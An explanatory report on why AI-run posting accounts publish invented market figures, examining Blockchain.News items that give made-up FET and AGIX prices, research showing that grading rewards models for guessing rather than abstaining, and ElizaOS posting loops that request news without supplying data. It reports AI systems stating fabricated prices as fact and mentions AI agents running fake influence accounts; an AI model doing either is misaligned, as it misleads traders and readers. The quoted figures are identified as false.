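# Why AI-run social media accounts invent market figures, and how readers can check them

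## What an AI-run posting account is and what an invented market recap looks like

An AI-run posting account is a social media account whose posts come from a computer program, without a person approving each one. Many of these accounts comment on markets, especially cryptocurrencies and NFTs (non-fungible tokens, blockchain entries that represent ownership of a digital item such as a picture). Some publish exact prices, sales and trading volumes that match no record. Readers can easily miss this because an invented price looks like a real one and is often attributed to a reputable data company.

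### The model, the agent and the operator

A language model writes the account's posts. It is a program trained on large amounts of existing text, and it produces new text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model can't publish anything by itself, so the account also needs a posting agent, which is software that requests a post from the model, usually on a timer, and publishes the result on a platform such as X, formerly Twitter. The operator is the person or company that set up the agent and controls its instructions. The operator picks the account's name, tone and subjects, but may not see a post until it is public, if at all.

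The term "AI agent" covers more than posting accounts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for such programs, defines them as autonomous systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act to reach goals. Many write code or run errands and never post, but crypto has attracted agents that do. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of agents in blockchain-based services, lists Aixbt, which supplies research on tokens and on the stories traders are following, and NS3, an agent for crypto journalism in several languages. Operators don't have to build the software themselves. *Eliza* (2025) describes a ready-made framework for crypto agents, including agents that interact with other users on Twitter, Discord and Farcaster.

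A market recap is a short post or article that summarises recent prices, sales or trading volume (the total traded in a stated period on stated venues). A machine-written recap can be harmless. On 9 November 2025, Coinbase (2025), a large crypto exchange, showed one labelled "AI generated" on its page for a token called FET. It was a single sentence that described a sharp daily price drop and declining trading activity without giving any numbers. The same page showed the exchange's own count of traders, which was down 57%.

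### Four faults that look alike

A bad number can get into a recap by quite different routes, and the remedy depends on the route.

An invented figure is a number that a model states as fact without taking it from any record or any data available to it. Researchers use a broader term, hallucination, for any fluent output that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Anyone who looks for the source of an invented figure finds either nothing or a record with a different number.

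A misreported figure starts from a real record, but someone makes an error in reporting it. The exchange OKX's page *Fetch.ai price* lists the all-time low of FET as $0.344, on 7 April 2025. CoinGecko, which collects prices from many exchanges, puts it below one cent, in March 2020. The OKX number presumably covers trading on OKX alone. Anyone who repeated it as the lowest price FET ever reached would be wrong, but a checker could trace the mistake to a genuine page and correct it.

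Accurate figures can mislead too. Aki, in *Fetch.ai Surges 34% in a Week*, reported that FET gained more than 34% in the week to 14 April 2025. The token was still near $0.50, down from above $2.20 in December 2024. Three days later, Bybit's *Convert FET to USD* (2025) showed a weekly gain of 3.5%. Both percentages can be right because they were measured from different starting points. Further down, Aki gave the December price and an estimate that more than 80% of holders had losses, but a recap that repeated only the headline would omit both.

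A false statement can also be a lie, meaning that a person knows it is false and uses the account to spread it. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article relaying a New York Times report, described groups linked to Iran, China and Israel that used AI agents to run fake accounts with limited human input. Those were influence campaigns, but an operator could also write a false price into an agent's instructions, and the model would then repeat a figure the operator had invented. Outsiders can seldom tell from the post alone whether the operator or the model invented a figure. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that observers of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, cannot see the instructions that configure each agent.

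### How a joke became a rally

Blockchain.News' *NFT Market Insights* is a good example. The crypto news site published it in its "flash news" feed on 15 April 2025. The feed is not a social media account, but its items are market recaps based on social media posts, and they are long enough to check in detail.

The post that prompted this one came from @NFT5lut, an account described in its profile as a guardian of "our meme ponds". It was a joke about dating and mentioned no token, price or market. The writer knew "a lot of baddies" (attractive, confident people) but hoped to "meet the pinnacle of the ultimate baddie".

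The item describes the joke as "a significant market event". It reports that FET, the token of the AI project Fetch.AI, rose from $2.15 to $2.30 in the 15 minutes after 10:00 a.m. EST, on volume 25% above the previous hour's average of 1.5 million tokens. AGIX, the token of another AI project, SingularityNET, reportedly rose from $0.85 to $0.92. At 10:30, according to the item, the Fear and Greed Index, a gauge of mood in the crypto market, shifted from "Neutral" to "Greed". The item cites eight data providers, including CoinMarketCap and Etherscan, each with a date but no link. It ends by advising readers to watch the social media posts of influential figures.

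FET's price is the easiest part to test. Motley Fool Canada's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2026), a data page dated 5 March 2026 that uses the token's newer name, gives a range of $0.14 to $0.98 for the preceding year. An undated CoinCheckup page gives almost the same range, $0.1384 to $0.9880. The year before 5 March 2026 includes 15 April 2025, so on these figures FET never came near $2.15 that morning. Motley Fool Canada's older *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2025) gives a higher maximum of $1.65 for the year to 24 December 2025, which is still well below $2.15.

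A yearly range is only a summary, so it helps to have dated prices from the days around the joke.

| Date | FET price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | $0.344 (low) | OKX |
| 14 April 2025 | about $0.502 | Aki |
| 15 April 2025 | $2.15, rising to $2.30 | Blockchain.News |
| 24 hours to the start of 17 April 2025 | $0.444 to $0.468 | Bybit |

The item could be right only if FET had quadrupled overnight and then lost the whole gain by about midnight, and the yearly ranges had left out the spike.

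The claim about market mood fails for another reason. The item credits the Fear and Greed Index to Alternative.me. That index updates once a day, at midnight UTC, according to Spark's *Crypto Fear & Greed Index*, a page that displays Alternative.me's data. ConvexTrade's *Crypto Fear & Greed Index in 2025* has 365 readings for the year, which matches that schedule. The index therefore could not have shifted at half past ten in the morning.

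AGIX had largely stopped trading by April 2025. Fetch.AI, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol had agreed to combine their tokens into one, FET. Fetch.AI's notice, *artificial superintelligence alliance update ASI token merger*, set 1 July 2024 as the date when exchanges would begin to delist AGIX and holders could start converting each AGIX into 0.43335 FET. Coinspeaker's *ASI Token Merger Shakes Up Crypto Market* reported that virtually all exchanges then dropped AGIX, and FX Empire's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET)* describes FET as the single remaining token. A little AGIX may still have traded on the remaining venues, but the item describes it as trading briskly on "major exchanges like Binance and Coinbase". The item's price also looks wrong given the conversion rate. With FET at 50 cents, one AGIX was worth about 22 cents, roughly a quarter of the $0.85 in the item.

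Invention, perhaps with a price level left over from older text in a model's training data, explains the whole item better than a misreported figure does. A price feed that had stuck a year earlier could account for the level, since a CoinGecko page from about a month after 28 March 2024 shows FET moving between $1.96 and $2.21 in a day, and AGIX was still on the exchanges then. But a stuck feed would not produce a fifteen-minute jump that coincided with a joke, or a mid-morning move in a daily index.

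### Did a machine write it?

Nothing so far proves that a language model was involved, since a careless or cynical person could have made up the same numbers. The item has no byline or note on how Blockchain.News produced it, and the publisher appears to have made no public statement about how it writes the feed. Linking the items to Blockchain.News also requires a small inference, because they sit on a mirror address, though the pages carry the publisher's name and, in at least one case, its contact email. Machine authorship is an inference too, and the best evidence for it is an item that appeared seven months later.

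On 17 November 2025, the crypto outlet Decrypt posted a link to an article about five signs that a machine wrote a text. Blockchain.News' *AI-Written Content Detection and Trading Risk* (2025) opens by saying that Decrypt's post does not disclose the five signs, followed by the request "please provide the full article text". A chatbot replies this way when a user forgets to attach the material for a task, and the request makes no sense as a message to traders. The analysis below it lists five signs anyway, including hallucination.

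Other leftovers make it hard to believe that anyone read the text before it was posted. It contains the phrase "Without real-time data" and what look like scraps of instructions about search engines ("Emphasizing SEO-friendly keywords", "Voice search optimized"). It ends with "(Word count: 852)".

Right after the admission about real-time data, the item gives the token FET "support" (a price at which buyers tend to step in) near $1.50 and "resistance" (the same for sellers) at $2.00. Forexsrovnavac (2025), a Czech price-comparison site, listed FET at $0.242 on 31 October, and Motley Fool Canada listed it at $0.20 on 24 December. The item also suggests a stop-loss (an order to sell if the price falls to a set level) at $1.40, which was around six times what the token was worth.

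An item from earlier in the year resembles the April one more closely. On 25 January 2025, an X user replied to another user's post with a few Chinese characters meaning "Yes, it's fake". It is unclear what was fake. Blockchain.News' *Analysis of Potential Fake Cryptocurrency News by @ai_9684xtpa* attributes a $1.5 billion fall in the value of AI tokens within half an hour to this reply. The item may have focused on AI tokens because the user's handle begins with "ai".

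The January item's FET price before the supposed crash, $1.20, is plausible for the date because it falls within the range in Motley Fool Canada's December snapshot. But it is inconsistent with the item's starting price for AGIX, $0.78. At the fixed conversion rate, one AGIX would have turned into 52 cents' worth of FET, and nobody had a good reason to pay 50% more than that for the old token. The item's summary advises traders to verify news before they act on it, and they could find this error without looking up an outside price.

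The January and April items also follow the same outline. Each starts with a price move, then gives volumes, "trading implications", the same two technical indicators and some counts of blockchain activity, and ends with trading opportunities where AI and crypto meet. They differ only in direction, with a crash in January and a rally in April. A person could fill in a template like that, but would also notice that some of the posts have nothing to do with markets, and the feed shows little sign that anyone noticed. Blockchain.News' *NFT5lut Highlights Shifting NFT Market Sentiment* (2025) presents a crude joke about marriage from the same account as evidence that investors are rehabilitating unloved NFT projects. Blockchain.News' *NFT Market Sentiment Update* (2025) bases a report on trader sentiment on the words "Low iq post".

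The crypto publisher Blockworks, by contrast, has an *Editorial AI Policy* that forbids AI-generated facts, statistics, quotes and citations. A newer copy of the policy commits Blockworks to having a person review any AI-generated content before publishing it.

### How common the fault is

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI-run accounts publish invented market figures. The nearest thing to a headline number concerns Moltbook, a network modelled on the discussion site Reddit that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Agents there sign up with a software key and can link themselves to a human operator, though they need not, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Within three weeks the site had more than 1.4 million posts, by the count in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*

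Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and checking facts, reported in *MoltBook’s Viral Agent Posts Produce 3 x More Harmful Factual Errors* that Moltbook posts contained three times as many harmful inaccuracies as Reddit posts on the same topics. Its researchers gathered "hundreds" of Moltbook posts that were trending on X, sorted them into categories such as crypto, markets and technical claims, and picked a matching sample from Reddit. The company's own fact-checking models classed the material as correct, unverifiable, clearly incorrect or harmful if believed. One financial claim it objected to was "Platform token hit $91M in 2 days".

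The company used the tool it sells, its director of marketing and sales wrote the report, and the page includes an invitation to try the product. These are reasons for care, but the gaps in the method matter more. The report gives no exact sample size and no error rate for the checker. It also omits the two underlying rates, so the baseline for the threefold figure is unclear. It shows no record that contradicts the $91 million, so an agent may have invented that figure, garbled it or got it right. The total also mixes market claims with different material, such as a remark that human consciousness is neurochemical.

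Two features of the comparison may have widened the gap. First, the sample consists of posts that went viral, which are a poor guide to ordinary posts because attention on Moltbook is so uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts drew 96.64% of all upvotes. Second, Originality.ai described the Moltbook posts as more technical and assured, and the Reddit posts as having more opinion. Some of the threefold difference could therefore come from Moltbook posts containing more claims that can be checked and marked wrong.

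Some Moltbook accounts may be run by people. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found posting patterns that suggest heavy automation, including one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. But the study did not verify that all the accounts were non-human, and it lists the lack of a comparison with a human platform as its most important gap.

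Independent studies of Moltbook measure problems related to invented figures. *Behind the Prompt* covers 370,737 posts, of which about a third were exact duplicates and 51.3% were removed by a filter for low quality, though a low-quality post can still be true. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing language model on 232,000 Moltbook posts and their comments, and its truthfulness score dropped from 0.366 to 0.187. This suggests the posts are bad training material, but it doesn't show how many are false, and training on any careless, chatty text might have caused some of the same drop.

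Professional fact-checkers cannot supply the missing rate either. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, and others like it choose claims that seem worth checking, and that what they publish leans towards claims that turned out false. Their archives are therefore useful for finding cases but not for estimating how common they are.

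Automated checking could in principle cover a random sample, but checkers give conflicting results. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) is an audit of Reddit Answers, a feature that writes replies to questions from Reddit users' comments. Unlike a posting agent, it has source material to work from. The auditors put 2,000 of its claims through two checkers. MiniCheck, a program that tests claims against documents, marked 28.8% as unsupported, and a language model acting as judge marked 11.0%. The two overlapped little, with 8.7% of the claims failing both tests and 31.1% failing at least one. When the evidence was comments that the system had retrieved but not shown to the user, the checkers agreed hardly more often than chance would produce. The auditors declined to treat either one as authoritative, and the same caution applies to Originality.ai's single in-house checker. Both checkers found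 the highest share of unsupported claims in finance, at 37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for the language model.

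## First explanation: models are trained to guess

The first explanation is that a language model with no record of a price writes a number anyway, rather than leaving the price out or saying it doesn't know, because its training rewarded guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, makes the fullest case for this view. The paper argues that pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, produces confident errors. It also argues that post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer, fails to remove those errors because the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

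*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in Nature, describes a small test from November 2025 that asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude named a closed-end fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, ChatGPT gave a mathematical-sounding phrase, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it didn't know.

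### Why predicting text produces errors

False training data causes some false output, but the paper's main theorem assumes that every training document is true. The theorem links writing to an easier task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier (a program that sorts items into groups) labels each text as valid or as an error. Half of the texts come from the same source as the training documents, so they are valid. The other half are picked at random from all plausible errors. A language model can do this sorting without extra training because it gives every possible text a probability. A text counts as valid if its probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of plausible errors, and as an error otherwise.

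Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

err ≥ 2 × iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and iiv is the share of texts it misclassifies in the Is-It-Valid task. |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| is the number of plausible errors, so |V|/|E| is tiny when plausible errors far outnumber valid texts. δ (delta) measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the real frequency of those texts in the source.

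The proof covers the two ways to missort a text. In the first, the model gives an error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. The model is then more than twice as likely to write that error as the sorting task is to contain it, since its probability in the task is only 1/(2|E|). In the second, some valid texts fall below the cut-off. A well-calibrated model gives all the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the source. Few of these texts are valid, and each valid one has a very low probability, so most of the total must belong to errors.

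Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to sort correct words from misspelt ones, and the bound is then close to zero. No pattern reveals a stranger's birthday, so a classifier can do little better than chance at telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones. That puts iiv near one half and the bound near 1.

The theorem is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. The theorem also implies that a model that never errs on such facts must be badly calibrated. Post-training can give up calibration to avoid these errors, which is a good trade according to the paper.

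### Facts that appear only once

A further theorem gives a number for what the authors call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which chance alone determines, so the answers to other questions are no help. Abstention also counts as valid. For any training method that learns from N examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

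The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N. The symbol m stands for the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. ln is the natural logarithm, and err and δ mean the same as before, except that the cut-off is now 1/m.

For birthdays, m is 364. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear once, the second term is about 0.0055 and the next, the correction for sample size, is about 0.0050. A perfectly calibrated model must then get at least about 19% of its output wrong. With only a million examples, that correction grows to about 0.12 and the bound drops below 8%. The paper also describes a method whose error rate hardly exceeds sr, so no one can prove a much higher bound.

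Facts that a model has seen only once matter because they help estimate how many facts it has never seen, which are the ones that cause trouble. The method comes from Alan Turing. If many items in a sample turn up only once, the sample has probably missed many more, and the share of items seen once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already used this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, in a simpler setting without questions or abstention. Their example was a post about who ate which sandwich, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, about half of the ones that a calibrated model writes should be false.

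The bound doesn't explain every invention. Models are known for making up references to articles, even though most real articles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

### Yesterday's sale

Market recaps fit the theorem badly. The singleton rate estimates how often a model will be asked unfamiliar questions when those questions come from the same mix as its training data. No estimate is needed for a sale made yesterday, because it can't be in that data. The model can get the price right only by luck or by extrapolating from older prices. Extrapolation can produce a plausible figure because a token's price isn't arbitrary in the theorem's sense, since last month's price narrows it down.

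*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) applies somewhat more closely to a market recap. It defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. It proves that, in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is well calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. One assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is crude for a token price but less so for the auction price of a one-off picture.

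Neither theorem explains why the model writes a price when it could decline. Pretraining partly explains this. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model is unlikely to break off and admit ignorance if its training documents contain no such retractions, and market reports presumably contain very few. After "FET rose to", almost any published article gives a number, so a model that predicts text well will too. Post-training could still teach it to decline, so the paper's argument about grading matters more for recaps than its theorems do.

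### What a guess is worth

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a sale price correctly, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever there is any chance of being right. A recap with five independent figures, each with a 5% chance of being right, would be entirely correct about once in 3.2 million attempts, but under all-or-nothing grading, writing it still has a higher average score than declining.

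Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold the examiner picks. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula and the Nature version give 3.) The same guess now scores 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.80 on average, and abstaining still scores 0. In general, a model with probability p of being right should answer only if p is greater than (1−p) × t/(1−t), which simplifies to p > t.

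| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks to see how often models can guess without penalty. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

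An experiment in the Nature version shows how such scores can discourage developers from adopting a change that reduces errors. The researchers had each of four leading models of late 2025 answer every question twice and abstain unless the two answers agreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who judges models by accuracy would reject the change. With a one-point penalty for errors, all four models' scores improved, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

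This is good evidence about incentives, but it doesn't measure what happens in a developer's training. The authors infer that test scores guide the choice of data, designs and training methods, so models end up suited to the tests. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment by the same team that comes closer to a direct test. They trained some copies of three small or mid-sized models with one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and other copies with a penalty for errors. When tested on new questions with errors penalised, the copies trained without the penalty scored worse in all six comparisons. On one dataset, the largest model averaged about −0.35 after training without the penalty and −0.04 after training with it. A score as low as −0.35 is possible only with frequent wrong answers. The scoring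 favoured the copies trained with the penalty, but the reward alone still made a large difference to how the same model behaved.

### How a model settles on an answer

Some researchers look for the source of guessing in a model's internal parts. Earlier studies traced certain hallucinations to circuits that recognise names and sometimes misfire. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a model answer rather than abstain when a question has no available answer.

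Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible next piece of text a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among pieces that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among pieces that would begin something like "I don't know". They call the difference the commit-abstain margin. If it is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. They measured the margin in ten open models from five families, each with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

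The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was still zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions. That share ranged from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

To find the parts responsible, the team put an adjustable gate on each attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) and each MLP sublayer (a part that processes the information at one position). They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed every gate toward open in one run and toward closed in another. They labeled parts whose gates stayed shut in the first run "abstention-promoting" and parts whose gates stayed open in the second "commitment-promoting". These parts, a median of 5.2% of the total, make up the circuit.

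The commitment-promoting parts tend to appear earlier in the model. By 60% to 70% of the way through the layers, more than twice as many commitment-promoting as abstention-promoting parts had appeared, and the numbers evened out only near the end. The push towards answering therefore builds up first, and the correction comes late and is often too weak. When the researchers amplified the commitment-promoting parts by up to three times, the models wrongly answered 41.8% of unanswerable questions, up from 29.6%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts by the same amount lowered the rate to 19.7%, but the models then refused more questions that they could have answered. Even amplifying the abstention-promoting parts a thousandfold didn't eliminate the false answers.

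When the team removed the commitment-promoting parts, the models mostly switched from abstaining to answering, although the name suggests they would abstain more. The team's explanation is that these parts also carry the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That is plausible, but it would mean that the picture of an early push and a late brake is too simple.

Yesterday's price is an unanswerable question for a posting agent without market data, so the finding is relevant to recaps. But the study tested fairly small models that were answering questions, and nobody has yet looked for the same circuit in a model writing a post in character. The circuit also doesn't show where the early push came from. Training that rewards guesses could be one source, though the study didn't compare models before and after such training.

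### Telling the model what an error costs

If models guess because tests reward it, one simple remedy would be to state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues tried this with their four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

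Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt. He gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply only with the answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. This increase does not show that the models were following the scoring rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model more cautious, but it changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by −5.5 points without it.

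In a further test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models from outside the main group did much better on this comparison, but the threshold still had little effect on their decisions about their own answers.

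The main test used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Moon's further trials stopped at 32 billion, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems. The four models in the Nature paper did at least change in the intended direction. But if an operator adds "only post figures you are 90% sure of" to a persona prompt (the standing instructions for a posting agent), the 90% may have no effect. Telling the model an acceptable way to decline seems to have more effect.

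### If abstention can be taught, is guessing inevitable?

One objection to this explanation is that developers can train a model to abstain, so guessing would be their choice, and no theorem about prediction would justify it. The theorists agree with much of this. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their bound as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of stored answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, also rejects inevitability because models can abstain when uncertain. The bounds apply to models fresh from pretraining, and hardly anyone runs a posting agent on one.

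Training models to say "I don't know" had mixed results in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The study used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the reward for "I don't know" varied. When that reward was 0.3 points, answering earned more on average only if the model was more than 65% likely to be right. With this reward, the share of medical multiple-choice questions that a small Qwen model got wrong fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the share it got right fell almost as much, from 67.5% to 48.0%. A smaller model, Granite, abstained on every question under the same reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain Granite's result.

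On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" to begin with, so training had no abstentions to reward and the model kept answering everything. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of the problems, but gave fewer correct answers.

Terven and colleagues explain the same problem arithmetically. Their method compares several sampled replies to one question and reinforces those that score higher than the others. If every reply is an answer, a higher penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally, so the differences between them stay the same. The penalty affects what the model learns only when at least one reply is an abstention. In their main experiment, on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, three changes to the training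 procedure produced no consistent gain across repeated runs.

They had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a simpler confidence filter released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but still scored below a system that always abstains, because what it had learned from trivia questions didn't transfer well enough. For a posting agent, that training would have to transfer even further, from trivia to the price of a token this morning.

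So the objection refutes any claim that models have to guess. The explanation still holds, because it is about what developers have chosen to reward, and these experiments suggest that changing the reward changes the behaviour. They also suggest that nobody has a reliable method yet, at least for small open models, and that rewarding caution too much makes a model useless. A company that sells a chatbot has an obvious reason to reward caution too little instead.

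Training a model to abstain can also be fragile. Moon trained one of his models to abstain according to the stated threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions. He then put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before each question, and it answered at least 93%. Operators of posting agents routinely give instructions about length and tone. No one has tested whether those instructions undo a model's training in the same way, but this should be tested before anyone relies on a model's good record in question-answering.

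These experiments also differ from posts because each test question allows either one short answer or one abstention, while a recap can contain both. The Blockchain.News item about Decrypt's article contained a request for the missing text, followed by a full analysis. In a chat, the user could have read the request and pasted in the article.

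## Second explanation: the posting software asks for news and supplies no data

The second explanation puts the main fault in the posting software. The software prompts the model for news without supplying any, then publishes whatever text comes back as a finished post, usually with nobody available to provide the missing information. On this view, the model's tendency to guess is a lesser problem, because a careful operator would never ask it for a sale price without giving it the sales record.

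Outsiders can rarely inspect the software behind a particular account. But the developers of ElizaOS, the ready-made framework for crypto agents that appeared earlier as Eliza, publish working examples. These show what goes into a posting loop, the timed cycle in which software prompts a model for a post and publishes the output.

### One turn of the loop

A tutorial from elizaOS gives the full code of an example account that posts about AI. To run it, an operator needs access keys for Twitter and for OpenAI's models, but none for a data service. The program posts once when it starts. After that, a timer fires every four hours, and the program goes through five steps:

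1. It draws one of eight topics at random, such as "automation" or "AI ethics".
2. It inserts the topic into a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for a tweet of 100 to 280 characters in an "Engaging, insightful, authentic" style and ends with "Just return the tweet text, nothing else."
3. It sends this to the model together with the persona prompt.
4. It removes any quotation marks around the reply, and shortens the reply if it runs over 280 characters.
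5. It publishes the result.

The persona prompt tells the model to share "interesting facts" and refer to current trends, but no step looks anything up. As in the tutorial, the software picks the topic for the Twitter template at random from the agent's list, according to a summary by elizaOS (2025) of a developer's reply to a user on the project's Discord server in February 2025.

The loop also has no way to skip a post. If the model wrote that it had no information about the topic, the program would tweet that sentence. If the model returned nothing, the program would try to publish an empty post, and only an error from Twitter would stop it.

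The framework's standard Twitter plugin gives the model a little more information. According to a guide from elizaOS, it supplies recent tweets, trending topics, the persona and some sample posts. The model can learn from a trending topic that people are talking about a token, but not what happened to it. The plugin posts only after an operator turns posting on. It then posts every 90 to 180 minutes by default, or about 8 to 16 times a day, whether or not there is any news. The only check the guide specifies before publication is on length, and a post that is too long goes out as a thread.

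This is fairly harmless for a topic like AI ethics, because a model can write an opinion without data, and a dull tweet about automation doesn't mislead anyone.

### Sample posts about events that never happened

ElizaOS personas usually include sample posts, which show the model how the account should sound. Many of the samples in the documentation are questions or mild opinions, but others report events. One of elizaOS's example bots has the sample "Building in public update: Just crossed 1000 users!" The bot is a template for others to copy, so it has no product and can't have any users. In other samples, the account announces "Day 30 of building in public" or draws a lesson from "yesterday's debugging session". In one from the Twitter tutorial, it has "Just deployed a new feature".

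A programmer who reads these sample posts understands that they are placeholders, but the prompt doesn't label them that way. It presents them to the model as examples of what the account posts, and the most direct way to write another one like "Just crossed 1000 users!" is to change the number. The sample therefore sets a pattern as well as a tone, in which the account reports exact figures and a post can include a figure that has no source in the prompt.

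Other instructions for writing posts explicitly call for figures. A copy of LangChain's *Twitter/X Post Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, posted on an aggregator site, tells the model to "Use numbers or data when possible". The skill is meant for posts based on research findings "or a given topic". Using numbers is ordinary writing advice when the prompt includes findings, but if it gives only a topic, the model has to get the numbers from somewhere else.

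Such samples and instructions plausibly increase the number of invented figures, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. An operator could easily test this by running the same agent with and without the milestone posts and counting the figures that have no source.

### The same loop on yesterday's art sales

Suppose an operator replaces the eight topics with one, "yesterday's digital art sales", rewrites the persona as a market commentator, and changes nothing else. Four hours later, the program asks the model for an engaging, insightful tweet on that topic but gives it no list of sales. The model may well have the date, because ElizaOS normally adds the current time to the prompt, so it can put a correct date on a sale that never happened.

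The model could respond with a remark that would be true on any day, such as that collectors seem choosy. It could admit that it has no sales data. Or it could name a picture, a price and a buyer. The program would post any of these, because each is text that fits into a tweet. The first explanation gives reasons to expect the third response fairly often, since market reports nearly always contain numbers and most tests reward a guess. Because the loop runs so often, even occasional inventions add up. At six posts a day, an account that invented a figure in one post out of ten would publish more than 200 invented figures in a year.

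The Blockchain.News items look like the output of a loop of this kind. Training can explain why a model would make up a price for FET when someone asks for a market report, but not why anyone would request such a report about a joke on dating. A program that forwards each new post from a list of accounts, with a standing request for trading analysis, would make that request automatically. It would also explain the item about Decrypt's article, if the program passed on the post without the article. This is an inference from the published items, and nothing suggests that Blockchain.News uses ElizaOS in particular.

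### When a data call fails without telling the model

An operator who wants real figures can connect a data source through a provider, which in ElizaOS is a function that fetches information and adds it to the prompt. elizaOS's *Compose State Guide* includes sample code for a custom provider. If the call to the data service fails, the code writes the error to a log, where the operator may see it, and gives the model empty text. If the service responds but has no data, the code also gives the model empty text but logs nothing. The guide's sample for slow services stops waiting after five seconds and also gives the model empty text.

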